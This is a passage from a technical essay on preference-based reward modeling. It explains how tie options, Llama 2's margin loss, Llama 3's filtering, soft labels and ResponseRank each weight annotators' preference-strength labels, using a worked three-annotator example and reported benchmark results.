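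When DPO training begins at the reference model, as it usually does, every response starts with the same reward, so a tie produces no gradient and a model trained only on ties never changes. That model's wins suggest that training on nearly arbitrary choices with the standard loss did harm, but they can't show that the model learned anything useful from the ties.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also ran a simulation with a known reward, drawing choices and ties from the Rao-Kupper model. The standard model's errors in d were 0.02 to 0.04 larger than the tie model's. They also ran a test without tie labels, correcting the standard loss for the bias given by the formula above and training on Anthropic's original choices. With θ = 5, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53% to 60%. The corrected version of Pythia-2.8B beat the standard DPO version in 56% of comparisons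 judged by Llama and 54% of those judged by Qwen, excluding ties.

Chen and colleagues also made their ties automatically, for instance by choosing the two translations of a sentence with the closest quality scores. Performance fell when standard DPO had to treat one item in each tied pair as the winner. With Rao-Kupper or Davidson losses, models trained on both clear pairs and ties matched DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to their starting point. On held-out ties, the reward differences of a model trained only on clear pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version.

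For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues had professional annotators compare two videos for each prompt, with the option to call a tie, and collected 182,000 comparisons. A standard Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable reward differences, while a Rao-Kupper model with θ = 5 kept those differences near zero. This θ implies that people call a tie on two thirds of equal pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), also on video, uses the same value. In the running example, θ = 5 would give d = −ln 3, or about −1.10.

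Developers can also create ties that no annotator reported. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked annotators only whether a video passed or failed, then treated pairs of passing videos as ties, with half a vote for each video. This discourages the reward model from giving a few passing videos extreme scores, which a video generator could learn to exploit. They did not tie failing videos to each other, since one may be much worse than another. Ties therefore depend on each annotator's threshold for passing a video instead of their threshold for indifference, and a lenient annotator passes more videos that can be tied.

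To stop a reward model from rewarding irrelevant features, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, edit a preferred response so that only those features change, and train on the original and edited versions as a tie. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already rewards both responses equally, so they select ties where the model's rewards differ widely. This reduced reliance on the irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection of ties did.

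The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for something similar with 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have many correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. One of the benchmark team's own models scored 88 after ordinary Bradley-Terry training on chosen and rejected responses, so tie labels aren't necessary for a good result. The test concerns equal correctness, which is different from annotators being indifferent. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves these prompts out because they don't fit its setup.

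### The case for forbidding ties

Annotators who are tired, hurried or paid per task can press a tie button after a quick look, and a tie is hard to prove wrong. Removing the button may make them look more closely for a difference, and they can often find one. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that annotators could still tell apart videos to which they had given identical scores. Forced choices also reveal a slight preference shared by many annotators, which ties would hide.

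The usual reply is that forced choices between similar responses are mostly noise. Suppose Ana and Ben had no preference and flipped coins. Under forced choice, d would be −0.69 half of the time and 0.69 a quarter of the time, and A would get all three votes in the remaining quarter. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response would give −0.69 every time. Lian and colleagues agree that forced tie-breaking adds noise, but they doubt that a tie button solves the problem, because a common threshold for neutrality is hard to define. When five of their annotators tried both formats, agreement beyond chance (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.49 for pass-or-fail judgments and 0.35 for comparisons.

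The disagreement is partly about whether people who would call a tie still guess better than chance. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that they don't. Their theory imagines a two-step form that first offers a tie and then asks anyone who took it to choose anyway. A developer who used such a form could check whether two people who both called a tie on the same pair then choose the same response more than half the time. The effect would be hard to detect, though. If each has a 60% chance of picking a particular response, they agree only 52% of the time, and the developer would need about 2,500 such pairs for that rate to be two standard errors above chance. Agreement alone also wouldn't show that they had noticed a real difference in quality, since two people who always pick the longer response would agree too.

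## Llama 2: degrees of preference as margins

A tie button lets Ana and Ben report that they barely care, but it doesn't record which response they lean toward. In 2023 Meta collected both pieces of information by requiring annotators for its Llama 2 language models to choose a response and then say how much better it was.

### A choice plus a strength label

In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an annotator wrote a prompt and read two responses, which came from different versions of the model so that they would vary more. The annotator then chose one and labeled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Some were about helpfulness and others about safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

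The loss turns each label into a number, the margin m, and subtracts it from the reward gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

Meta tried two sets of margins. From the strongest label to the weakest, the large margins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the small ones are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A margin of 0 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With a margin of 3, the chosen response's score must lead by 3 more units to reach the same loss. In both sets, the margin for "significantly better" is three times the margin for "slightly better", for every annotator and every prompt.

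A margin works more like a minimum than a target. The loss keeps falling as the chosen response's reward moves further ahead, even if the annotator called that response only slightly better. No label therefore pulls the two rewards together the way a tie does. When an annotator picks "negligibly better / unsure", the choice still counts as a full ordinary preference.

### How much pull a margin adds

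Let g be r_chosen − r_rejected, the lead of the response that the annotator chose. (It equals d for a vote for B and −d for a vote for A.) The derivative of −log σ(g − m) with respect to g is −(1 − σ(g − m)), so the pull is

σ(m − g).

The table gives the pull of each label under the large margins.

| Label | m | Chosen response trails by 2 | Equal rewards | Leads by 2 | Leads by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
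| Significantly better | 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Better | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At equal rewards, the strongest label has about 1.9 times the pull of the weakest with the large margins, and about 1.5 times with the small margins. No margin could more than double the pull at equal rewards, because a choice without a margin already has a pull of 1/2 and no pull can exceed 1.

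This ratio changes during training. Compared with a margin of 0, a margin of m multiplies the pull by

σ(m − g) / σ(−g) = (1 + e^g) / (1 + e^(g − m)).

The multiplier is close to 1 when the reward model scores the chosen response far below the rejected one, and it approaches e^m, or about 20 for m = 3, when the chosen response scores far above. A strong label therefore adds little when the model's ranking contradicts the annotator's, because the gradient from that annotator's answer is already near its maximum. It adds most when the rankings already match. When the chosen response leads by 4, a "significantly better" vote produces 15 times the gradient of an "unsure" vote.

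Some developers use the word "margin" for a different method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model called INF-ORM. The language model GPT-4o graded how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one, and these grades became "margins" of 1, 3 and 10 that multiply the loss. At any given reward gap, a pair with the strongest label therefore adds ten times as much to the loss as a pair with the weakest.

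### The running example with margins

Ana and Ben now call B slightly better, and Chris calls A significantly better. With the large margins, the pulls balance when

2σ(1 − d) = σ(3 + d).

With x = e^d, this becomes x² − ex − 2e^(−2) = 0, which gives x ≈ 2.81 and d ≈ 1.03.

The margins increase B's lead from 0.69 to 1.03, although Chris, who has the strongest preference, wants A. At the forced-choice result of d = 0.69, the margins raise Chris's pull from 0.67 to 0.98, a gain of 0.31 that leaves it almost no room to grow. They raise Ana's and Ben's pulls from 0.33 to 0.58 each, a larger combined gain of 0.49, so d has to increase before the two sides balance again.

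Other labels give other results:

| Ana's and Ben's label for B | Chris's label for A | d, large margins | d, small margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (forced choice) | None (forced choice) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Slightly better | Significantly better | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Slightly better | Slightly better | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | Significantly better | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Significantly better | Significantly better | 3.00 | 1.20 |

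With the large margins, d depends mostly on the majority's label. If Ana and Ben switch from "slightly" to "negligibly", d falls by almost 1. If Chris switches from "slightly" to "significantly", it falls by only 0.17. An even larger margin for Chris would barely lower d further, and d would always stay above 1. This is because Chris's pull is always below 1, so Ana and Ben balance it with pulls below 1/2 each. Their pulls are σ(1 − d) each, which is below 1/2 only when d is above 1.

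The size of the margins also affects whether strength labels help A or B. In the second row of the table, the large margins increase B's lead compared with forced choice and the small ones slightly reduce it, though the three people gave the same answers both times. B leads in both cases, whereas treating the large margins as amounts of utility and adding them up would favor A by 3 to 2.

No combination of labels could put A ahead, because at d = 0 Ana and Ben have a combined pull of at least 1 and Chris's pull is always below 1. In a larger group, strong labels can overturn a majority only if it is smaller than two to one. With the large margins, a minority that always answers "significantly better" needs more than 34% of the votes to outweigh a majority that always answers "negligibly better", and more than 43% to outweigh one that always answers "slightly better".

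These calculations cover a single pair in isolation. A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so strong labels that fit the rest of the data can have more influence than the example suggests. They keep changing those parameters after milder labels have nearly stopped doing so.

### What Meta measured

Touvron and colleagues trained three versions of the helpfulness reward model: one without margins, one with the small margins and one with the large margins. They then measured each version's accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often it gave the higher reward to the response the annotator chose.

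| Accuracy (%) | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Margins helped most on pairs with the strongest label. On pairs with the weakest label, the large margins did slightly worse than both the small margins and no margin. We would expect this pattern from the pulls, because once the model ranks most pairs correctly, "significantly better" answers supply much of the remaining pull, and training favors whatever those pairs have in common. Touvron and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because they think accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model.

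The average gain is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches. Even if all 14,000 had been about helpfulness, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, though using the same pairs for all three versions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The margin never became standard practice, and Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, the improvements diminished with scale.

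### Rewards that split into two groups

The margins had a more visible effect on the reward scores. On the test set, these split into a high group and a low group, and the larger margins made the split more pronounced.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators choose B, 40% choose A, and all of them use the "significantly better" label. The reward gap d would be 0.41 without margins, but the large margins raise it to 2.32. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.32 would mean that 91% choose B. A modest majority can therefore produce a large gap, so d no longer shows how large the majority was.

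The effect of wider gaps between rewards depends on how the developer uses the rewards. For most versions of the chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which it has the model write several responses to a prompt and then trains it on the one with the highest reward. This method uses only the order of the rewards, so widening the gaps between them makes no difference.

Meta later added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm for which the size of the rewards does matter. Lambert explains that in PPO's family of algorithms, each update makes a response more or less likely in proportion to a score for how good it was. A response in the high group could therefore be strongly reinforced even if only a modest majority preferred it. If responses within that group score about the same, training does little to favor the best of them. Wider reward gaps also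 weaken the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dividing all rewards by a constant would correct a uniform stretch but wouldn't remove a split between high and low groups.

Touvron and colleagues recommend more work on calibrating rewards for this reason. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran PPO without the usual penalty, using reward models trained with and without margins. In both cases, the language model moved away from its starting point rapidly and unevenly late in training. Margins didn't prevent this instability and can't have been its only cause.

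### Changing labels and different annotators

As Llama 2's chat model improved, annotators used the mildest labels much more often and "significantly better" less often. Touvron and colleagues attribute the change to better responses, since two good ones are harder to choose between. The batches of comparisons also grew as Meta hired more annotators, and the last three contain 45% of the total.

The margins stayed the same while the response pairs changed. If annotators judge a gap relative to the gaps they usually see, the labels change meaning over time. Someone who now rarely sees a bad response may label a difference "significantly better" when they would have labeled it only "better" in the first batch, but the "significantly better" label still gets a margin of 3. If the labels kept their original meaning instead, people who joined late judged closer pairs and used weaker labels, so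 each of their answers had less influence than those of people who joined early.

People may also use the labels differently when they judge the same pairs. Suppose Chris uses the four labels, from strongest to weakest, for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of choices, while Ana uses them for 5%, 15%, 35% and 45%. With the large margins, Chris's average pull is 1.3 times Ana's when the two responses have equal rewards, and twice Ana's when the chosen response's reward is 2 higher. We can't tell from the labels whether Chris cares more, uses stronger words for the same feelings, or overstates them on purpose.

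Touvron and colleagues report accuracy by label and label shares by batch, but they report nothing by annotator, so we don't know how large such differences were at Meta. They did find that the choice of annotation vendor could make a marked difference in an earlier training stage, where people wrote example answers.

### Learning the size of each label

Meta set its margins by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that the margin loss doesn't explain how people choose a label. The expression σ(g − m) has the same form as the probability of choosing one response in Rao and Kupper's model of ties, with m as the threshold. That model assigns the remaining probability to ties and to choosing the other response, but in Llama 2's loss the probabilities of the possible answers don't add up to 1.

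Afsharrad and colleagues instead place all possible answers in order, from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", and learn the thresholds between them along with the rewards. Rao and Kupper's model is the version with three answers. Differentiating the new loss with respect to d gives

P(answers more favorable to B) − P(answers less favorable to B),

and the pull is the absolute value of this difference. A "slightly better" vote for B now raises d while the model expects weaker answers, and lowers it once the model expects stronger ones. Unlike a margin, the label therefore indicates both a minimum and a maximum.

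This makes mild labels weaker and can reverse the result of the running example. With illustrative thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on each side, Ana and Ben each have a pull of 0.44 at equal rewards, and Chris has a pull of 0.92. The fit puts A ahead by about 0.05, whereas the margin loss could never put A ahead with these three people.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two losses on two NVIDIA datasets, using three base models and two benchmarks. The better version of their method, which uses the same thresholds for A and B, scored higher than Llama 2's margins in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

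In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues checked whether the rewards reflected how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. They fitted thresholds to a model already trained with margins and used them to predict the labels of 448 held-out pairs. The predictions were within one step of the annotator's label for 49% of the pairs, compared with 73% for the model that had learned its thresholds during training. Meta introduced the margins to teach the model the size of each gap, but they did this rather poorly in this test.

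### Margins computed by a model

Strength labels take annotators time to provide, and most public datasets lack them. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, asked GPT-4 to label part of Anthropic's dataset on a four-level scale like Meta's. Training with margins based on these labels raised accuracy on the dataset's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. Other methods compute margins without labels, using the reward model's own scores or those of similar models. The margin then depends on how far a model's scores agree with the annotator's choice, rather than on how strong the annotator's preference was.

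Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each time in a different order, and set each pair's margin to the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one. (Their printed formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but this is presumably a misprint.) For about a quarter of the pairs the margin was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average. One pair had a margin of −5.86. Inside the logarithm, this would reduce the pair's pull at equal rewards from 0.5 to 0.003, so the annotator's answer would hardly affect training.

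Many of these answers may well be mistakes. Among the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, GPT-4 agreed with the annotator only 16% of the time. But someone with unusual tastes would also disagree with models trained mostly on other people's answers, and the method can't distinguish those tastes from mistakes. Some of Wang and colleagues' other variants flip the labels of suspect pairs, so the annotator's vote counts for the response they rejected.

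*ChARM* (Fang, Lin et al., 2025) also gives larger margins to answers that a model rates as likely. Its reward model, which can still generate text, judges chatbots that play fictional characters. The margin is the difference between how well this model predicts the words of the chosen response and those of the rejected one. As written, the formula adds up the prediction errors over all words, so a long rejected response tends to increase the margin regardless of quality. The full method ranked preferences 13% better than a standard Bradley-Terry model, but it also adds training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin alone.

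Two other methods give larger margins to pairs that are hard for a model to fit. Qin and colleagues compute the average lead of the chosen responses in each training batch and use it as the margin for every pair whose own lead is below average. Those pairs then have a pull above 1/2, and the rest keep their ordinary pull. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives larger margins to pairs whose responses are similar in content and close in reward, and smaller margins to easy pairs. This reverses Meta's rule, under which similar responses get the smallest margins. Both methods would tend to increase the pull of an annotator who disagrees with the current model, whereas Wang and colleagues' margins would reduce it.

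Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.8% on held-out comparisons, against 69.6% with a fixed margin of 1 for every pair and 68.8% with no margin. They took the last two figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. Increasing the influence of hard pairs also increases the influence of mislabeled ones, which are often hard to fit because their labels are wrong. In a separate test with 20% of the labels corrupted, their method still had the highest average accuracy.

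### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to collect preference strength from annotators. The annotator sees two comparisons, such as "A over B" and "C over D", and says which preference is stronger. Training then uses the current reward gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one.

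This question avoids part of the problem with utility scales. Multiplying all of Chris's utilities by four would not change which of his preferences is stronger, and someone who calls everything "significantly better" still has to put one preference above the other. But a single reward model fitted to everyone's answers still treats their gaps as if they were measured in the same unit.

Chittepu and colleagues haven't tried this with human annotators. They derived the answers from language models' scores or asked GPT-4.1 for them. They also used DPO instead of training a reward model. A language model trained with GPT-4.1's answers on 5,000 preferences beat one trained by ordinary DPO 62% of the time, according to a separate reward model. A version that used the score differences directly as margins won 57% of the time.

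Chittepu and colleagues' results also suggest that accuracy, which Meta used to compare its margins, is an incomplete test. On the full dataset, margins based on score differences raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 71.9%, but the language model trained with them beat the ordinary version 61% of the time. Another way of sampling the preference pairs raised accuracy to 80%, but the resulting language model won only 58% of the time. When they replaced the strength comparisons in that version with random ones, its accuracy rose slightly. Random comparisons contain no information about which preference is stronger, so the gain in accuracy probably came from comparing weak preferences more often.

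## Filtering, soft labels and ranking: other uses of strength labels

Llama 2's margin loss is one of several ways to use a strength label. Developers have also used the labels to choose which answers to train on, to set a target probability, and to rank each annotator's answers against one another. Ana, Ben and Chris get quite different weights depending on the method, even if their labels stay the same.

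### Llama 3: dropping mild preferences

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta again had annotators use four strength labels for its next model, with "marginally better" now the weakest. It then discarded every pair labeled "slightly better" or "marginally better". It also removed the margin, so "better" and "significantly better" had the same effect in training.

An answer therefore has either the ordinary Bradley-Terry pull or none. In the running example, filtering removes Ana's and Ben's answers and leaves only Chris's choice of A, so d falls without limit on this pair. In a real model, the other training data and the limited number of training steps would stop it. If Ana had said "better" instead of "slightly better", d would be 0. If both Ana and Ben had said "better", d would be 0.69, as with a forced choice.

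The filter also affects how much weight each annotator has across the dataset. In the previous section's example, Chris used the two stronger labels for 70% of choices and Ana used them for 20%, so Chris has 3.5 times as many answers as Ana in the filtered training data. With Llama 2's large margins, Chris's average pull was only 1.3 times Ana's when the rewards were equal. An annotator who never uses either of those labels has no weight under the filter, however many pairs they judge.

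The argument for filtering out mild preferences is that they are hard to predict, as Llama 2's accuracy figures showed. But the filter, like a tie button, also hides slight preferences that most people share. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that Meta wasted answers it had paid for, and that merging the two stronger labels also loses information.

Filtering also exaggerates reward gaps, for the same reason that dropping ties can. Suppose people use the thresholds from the previous section, saying "better" or "significantly better" only when their preference exceeds 1.5. If the true gap is 1, the votes left after filtering favor the better response by about 5 to 1, and the fitted gap is 1.6.

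Annotators' weight also depended on whether they edited responses and when they gave their answers. After choosing a response, annotators could edit it or prompt the model to improve it, so part of the data ranks three responses, with the edited one first. An annotator who does this contributes more comparisons than one who only chooses, and can reward something that neither original response contained. Meta trained its reward models on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Early annotators could therefore influence the final model through the reward model, which selected responses for other training, but not through the preference data used for DPO.

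### Labels as target probabilities

A soft label replaces the choice between A and B with a probability. If p is the target probability that B is better, the loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Its derivative with respect to d is

−p(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p)σ(d) = σ(d) − p,

so the pull is |p − σ(d)|. At p = 1 this is an ordinary vote for B, and at p = ½ it is the half-vote tie from earlier. In between, the label sets a specific gap as its goal. With a target of 0.6, a vote for B raises d until it reaches ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and lowers it after that. A margin for the same mild preference would never push d back down.

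When several people judge one pair, their pulls cancel when σ(d) equals the average of their targets. Suppose "slightly better" means 0.6 and "significantly better" means 1. Ana and Ben then have targets of 0.6 for B, and Chris, who strongly prefers A, has a target of 0. The average is 0.4, which gives

d = ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41.

A gets the higher reward. At equal rewards, Chris has a pull of 0.5 and Ana and Ben have 0.1 each, so it would take five people like Ana to balance Chris. This ratio comes entirely from the numbers that the developer assigned to the words, and other reasonable numbers give other winners:

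| Target for "slightly" | Target for the strongest label | "Slightly" votes that balance one strongest vote | Fitted d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 5.0 | −0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.13 |

The first row is only an illustration. The second uses numbers that Liu and colleagues suggest for a five-point scale, and the last uses numbers from their experiments. The third uses two of the four values (0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65) that Afsharrad and colleagues give as an example when describing how Apple used soft labels in 2024. With all four values and the labeling habits above, Chris's average pull at equal rewards is 1.5 times Ana's.

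### The wisdom of the crowd

Liu and colleagues justify soft labels by assuming only that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers B. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report on a contest to guess an ox's weight. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Likewise, no annotator needs to know how popular B is, as long as their errors average out.

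With a forced choice, this assumption holds if the annotators are a random sample of the population and each reports their own preference. If 80% of people prefer B, then on average 80% of the answers will be B. These conditions aren't enough for a finer scale. If the options are 0, 0.5 and 1, people could reach an average of 0.8 by answering "same" (0.5) 40% of the time and "B" (1) 60% of the time, but nothing guarantees that they will.

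Liu and colleagues prove that any two scales that satisfy the assumption have the same expected loss for every reward model, because the loss is linear in p. With enough data, a five-point scale then gives the same rewards as a forced choice, so people who care more get no extra weight. The running example violates the assumption, because two thirds of the people prefer B but the average target in the first row of the table is 0.4. Ana, Ben and Chris used the labels to say how much they cared, but the loss treated their answers as estimates of a vote share.

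To prevent this misreading, Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This makes the numbers less arbitrary, but it also asks annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. If Chris strongly prefers A but believes that most people prefer B, he would have to favor B to follow these instructions honestly. The reward model would then learn what annotators think other people want, and the labels would no longer record the preferences of annotators who know they are in the minority.

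Under the assumption, a finer scale does reduce noise. For the pair on which 80% of people prefer B, a forced choice has a variance of 0.16. If people use only the two options on either side of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.06 with three options and to 0.01 with the five options 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The main theorem is a related result about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. If each finer label is the average of the coarser labels it could stand for, the finer scale has an equal or lower complexity, and so an equal or better bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. By this measure, a finer scale is never worse than a forced choice and never better than the exact population share.

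The experiments support the theorem but can't test the assumption, because no people labeled the data. Liu and colleagues treated a strong existing reward model's probabilities as the true population shares, then generated labels that satisfied the assumption by design. They trained two small models five times with each scale and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of held-out comparisons from other sources.

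| Labels | Accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Accuracy of Gemma 2 2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three options | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five options | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding a middle option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the scales differed by less than a percentage point. Another test kept the number of pairs fixed and made between a quarter and three quarters of them ties. This brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the true ones but changed accuracy on RewardBench by less than two points in either direction.

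### When the same word means different probabilities

Suppose Ana and Ben say B is "slightly" better when they mean 75%, and Chris says A is "significantly" better when he means 85%. Their intended probabilities for B are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.15, which average 0.55 and would put B ahead by 0.20 in log-odds. If the developer instead reads "slightly" as 0.6 and "significantly" as 1, A leads by 0.41.

Such errors cancel across many annotators only if they are unrelated to the annotators' tastes. If people who like short answers also tend to use strong words, short answers will get rewards that are too high, and collecting more labels from the same population won't help. A developer could check for this by comparing how annotators label shared pairs, but pooled training discards the information needed to correct it.

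One response is to learn the meaning of the labels from the data, as Afsharrad and colleagues do with their thresholds. To simulate miscalibrated annotators, they moved between 25% and 100% of the labels by one step. The average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, close to the 0.84 for the original labels. But the thresholds are the same for everyone, so they can correct for a word that the whole group uses too freely but not for a difference between what Chris and Ana mean by "significantly". The score measures agreement with the benchmark, so it wouldn't show whether one group of annotators had gained influence over another.

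In Afsharrad and colleagues' main comparison, fixed soft labels did worse than learned thresholds in eleven of twelve cases, and worse than Llama 2's margins in eight. But the soft labels were better than margins at conveying the strength of a preference: in the label-prediction test from the previous section, their average error was 1.7 steps, compared with 2.2 for margins and 1.1 for learned thresholds. The differences in benchmark scores varied a lot between base models, so I wouldn't read much into the exact counts.

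### Ranking one person's answers

*ResponseRank* assumes only that when a person calls one preference "clear" and another "slight", that person feels more strongly about the first. It assigns no numbers to the labels and makes no assumption about how one person's "clear" compares with another's.

The method first divides the comparisons into groups called strata, within which the strength signal should mean roughly the same thing. For stated strengths, each annotator's answers form one stratum. The method then arranges answers from the same stratum into short rankings, from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains one reward model on all the rankings. It needs annotators' identities to build the rankings but not to train the model.

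Let g₁ be the lead of the chosen response in a comparison that the annotator called clear, and g₂ the lead in one that the same annotator called slight. The method adds an artificial third item, the anchor, with a fixed score of 0, and puts it last. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats the ranking as a series of choices. It picks the top item from all three, then the next from the remaining two:

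P(ranking) = [e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1)] · [e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, from the anchor. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. The anchor encodes which response the annotator chose in each comparison, because a negative lead would put that comparison below the anchor's 0. Without the anchor, the loss would depend only on the difference between g₁ and g₂, so both leads could be negative. If the ranking contains only one comparison, its probability is e^g / (e^g + 1) = σ(g), which is ordinary Bradley-Terry.

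Differentiating the loss shows how ranking two answers together changes their effect:

| Answers | Lead in both comparisons | Effect on the clear preference's lead | Effect on the slight preference's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked together | 0 | raises it, pull 0.67 | raises it, pull 0.17 |
| Ranked separately | 0 | raises it, pull 0.50 | raises it, pull 0.50 |
| Ranked together | 2 | raises it, pull 0.53 | lowers it, pull 0.35 |
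| Ranked separately | 2 | raises it, pull 0.12 | raises it, pull 0.12 |

When both leads are 0, the clear preference has four times the pull of the slight one. When both are 2, the model already scores the preferred response higher in both pairs, and most of the remaining pull separates the two leads.

An annotator therefore can't gain emphasis by calling everything clear. A ranking can't contain two answers of equal strength, so the method splits such answers into separate rankings, and the answers of someone who uses only one label count as ordinary votes. At equal rewards, the pull of their truly clear preference drops from 0.67 to 0.50. Their total pull across the two answers rises from 0.83 to 1, but the increase goes to the comparison they care less about.

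People's labeling habits also matter much less. Suppose we count the two stronger labels as "clear" and the two weaker ones as "slight", and, out of 100 answers each, Chris gives 70 clear ones and Ana gives 20. Chris's answers form 30 pairs and leave 40 unpaired, while Ana's form 20 pairs and leave 60 unpaired. At equal rewards, Chris's average pull is 0.45 and Ana's is 0.47, whereas the filter in Llama 3 would have given Chris 3.5 times Ana's weight.

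However, the method ignores real differences between people. If Chris cares deeply about every comparison and Ana about none, it treats their answers the same. It also treats a slight preference differently depending on whether the annotator had a clear one to pair it with. Ana gave all her slight preferences the same label, but at equal rewards the 20 paired ones each have a pull of 0.17 and the 60 unpaired ones each have a pull of 0.50.

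In the running example, each person judges only one pair, so there is nothing to rank and d is 0.69, the same as with a forced choice. The result changes if each person also judges a second, unrelated pair, in which Ana and Ben have a clear preference and Chris has a slight one. If other data fix the chosen response's lead at 1 in each of those pairs, d falls to −0.21 and A wins. If those leads can vary, d is 0.45 and B wins. How much Chris's strong preference counts depends on which other questions Chris answered and how the model scores them.

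### Testing the rankings

A simulation in *ResponseRank* shows that ranking preference strengths without strata can be worse than ignoring strength when groups have different scales. It used response times as the strength signal, on the theory that people decide faster when they have stronger preferences, and gave each of five groups its own random speed. With choices drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, a model trained on choices alone predicted 76.9% of held-out choices correctly, averaged over 100 runs. Ranking response times within each group raised this to 80.8%, while ranking them across groups lowered it to 71.0%. When all the groups had the same speed, both kinds of ranking scored about 81%, so keeping the groups separate lost almost no accuracy.

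The main test with human labels used MultiPref, in which two experts and two regular crowdworkers judged each pair and marked each preference as clear or slight. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair, dropped ties (about 26% of judgments), and repeated everything with 30 random seeds. They scored the models on RewardBench 2.

| Training method | RewardBench 2 score (%) |
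|---|---|
| Choices only (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random rankings of two | 47.7 |
| Response time, ranked within annotators and text lengths | 47.2 |
| Stated strength, ranked within annotators | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

Stated strength gained only 0.6 points over choices alone (p = 0.414), so a difference at least this large would be quite common if the labels had no effect. The labels seem to contain some information, since random rankings scored 5.5 points lower, but that information did little more than offset the harm done by imposing a ranking. One reason may be that slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, which left 33% of the comparisons without a partner. The researchers also consider self-reported preference strength noisy.

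Using agreement between annotators as a training signal raised the model's score by 3.0 points. The model also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final score of the choice-only version. But computing agreement required four people to answer each pair, so this didn't reduce the total amount of annotation.

The agreement score also brings back the assumption that ranking within annotators was meant to avoid, because it counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5 for everyone. It subtracts one side's total from the other's, divides by the number of annotators, and compares pairs across the whole dataset without strata. Changing the value of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference to the results, so the exact value may not matter much for accuracy, but it could still matter for a particular pair. In the running example, Chris's clear preference for A cancels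 Ana's and Ben's slight preferences for B, and the agreement score is (1 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 0. At 0.25 the score would favor A, and at 0.75 it would favor B.

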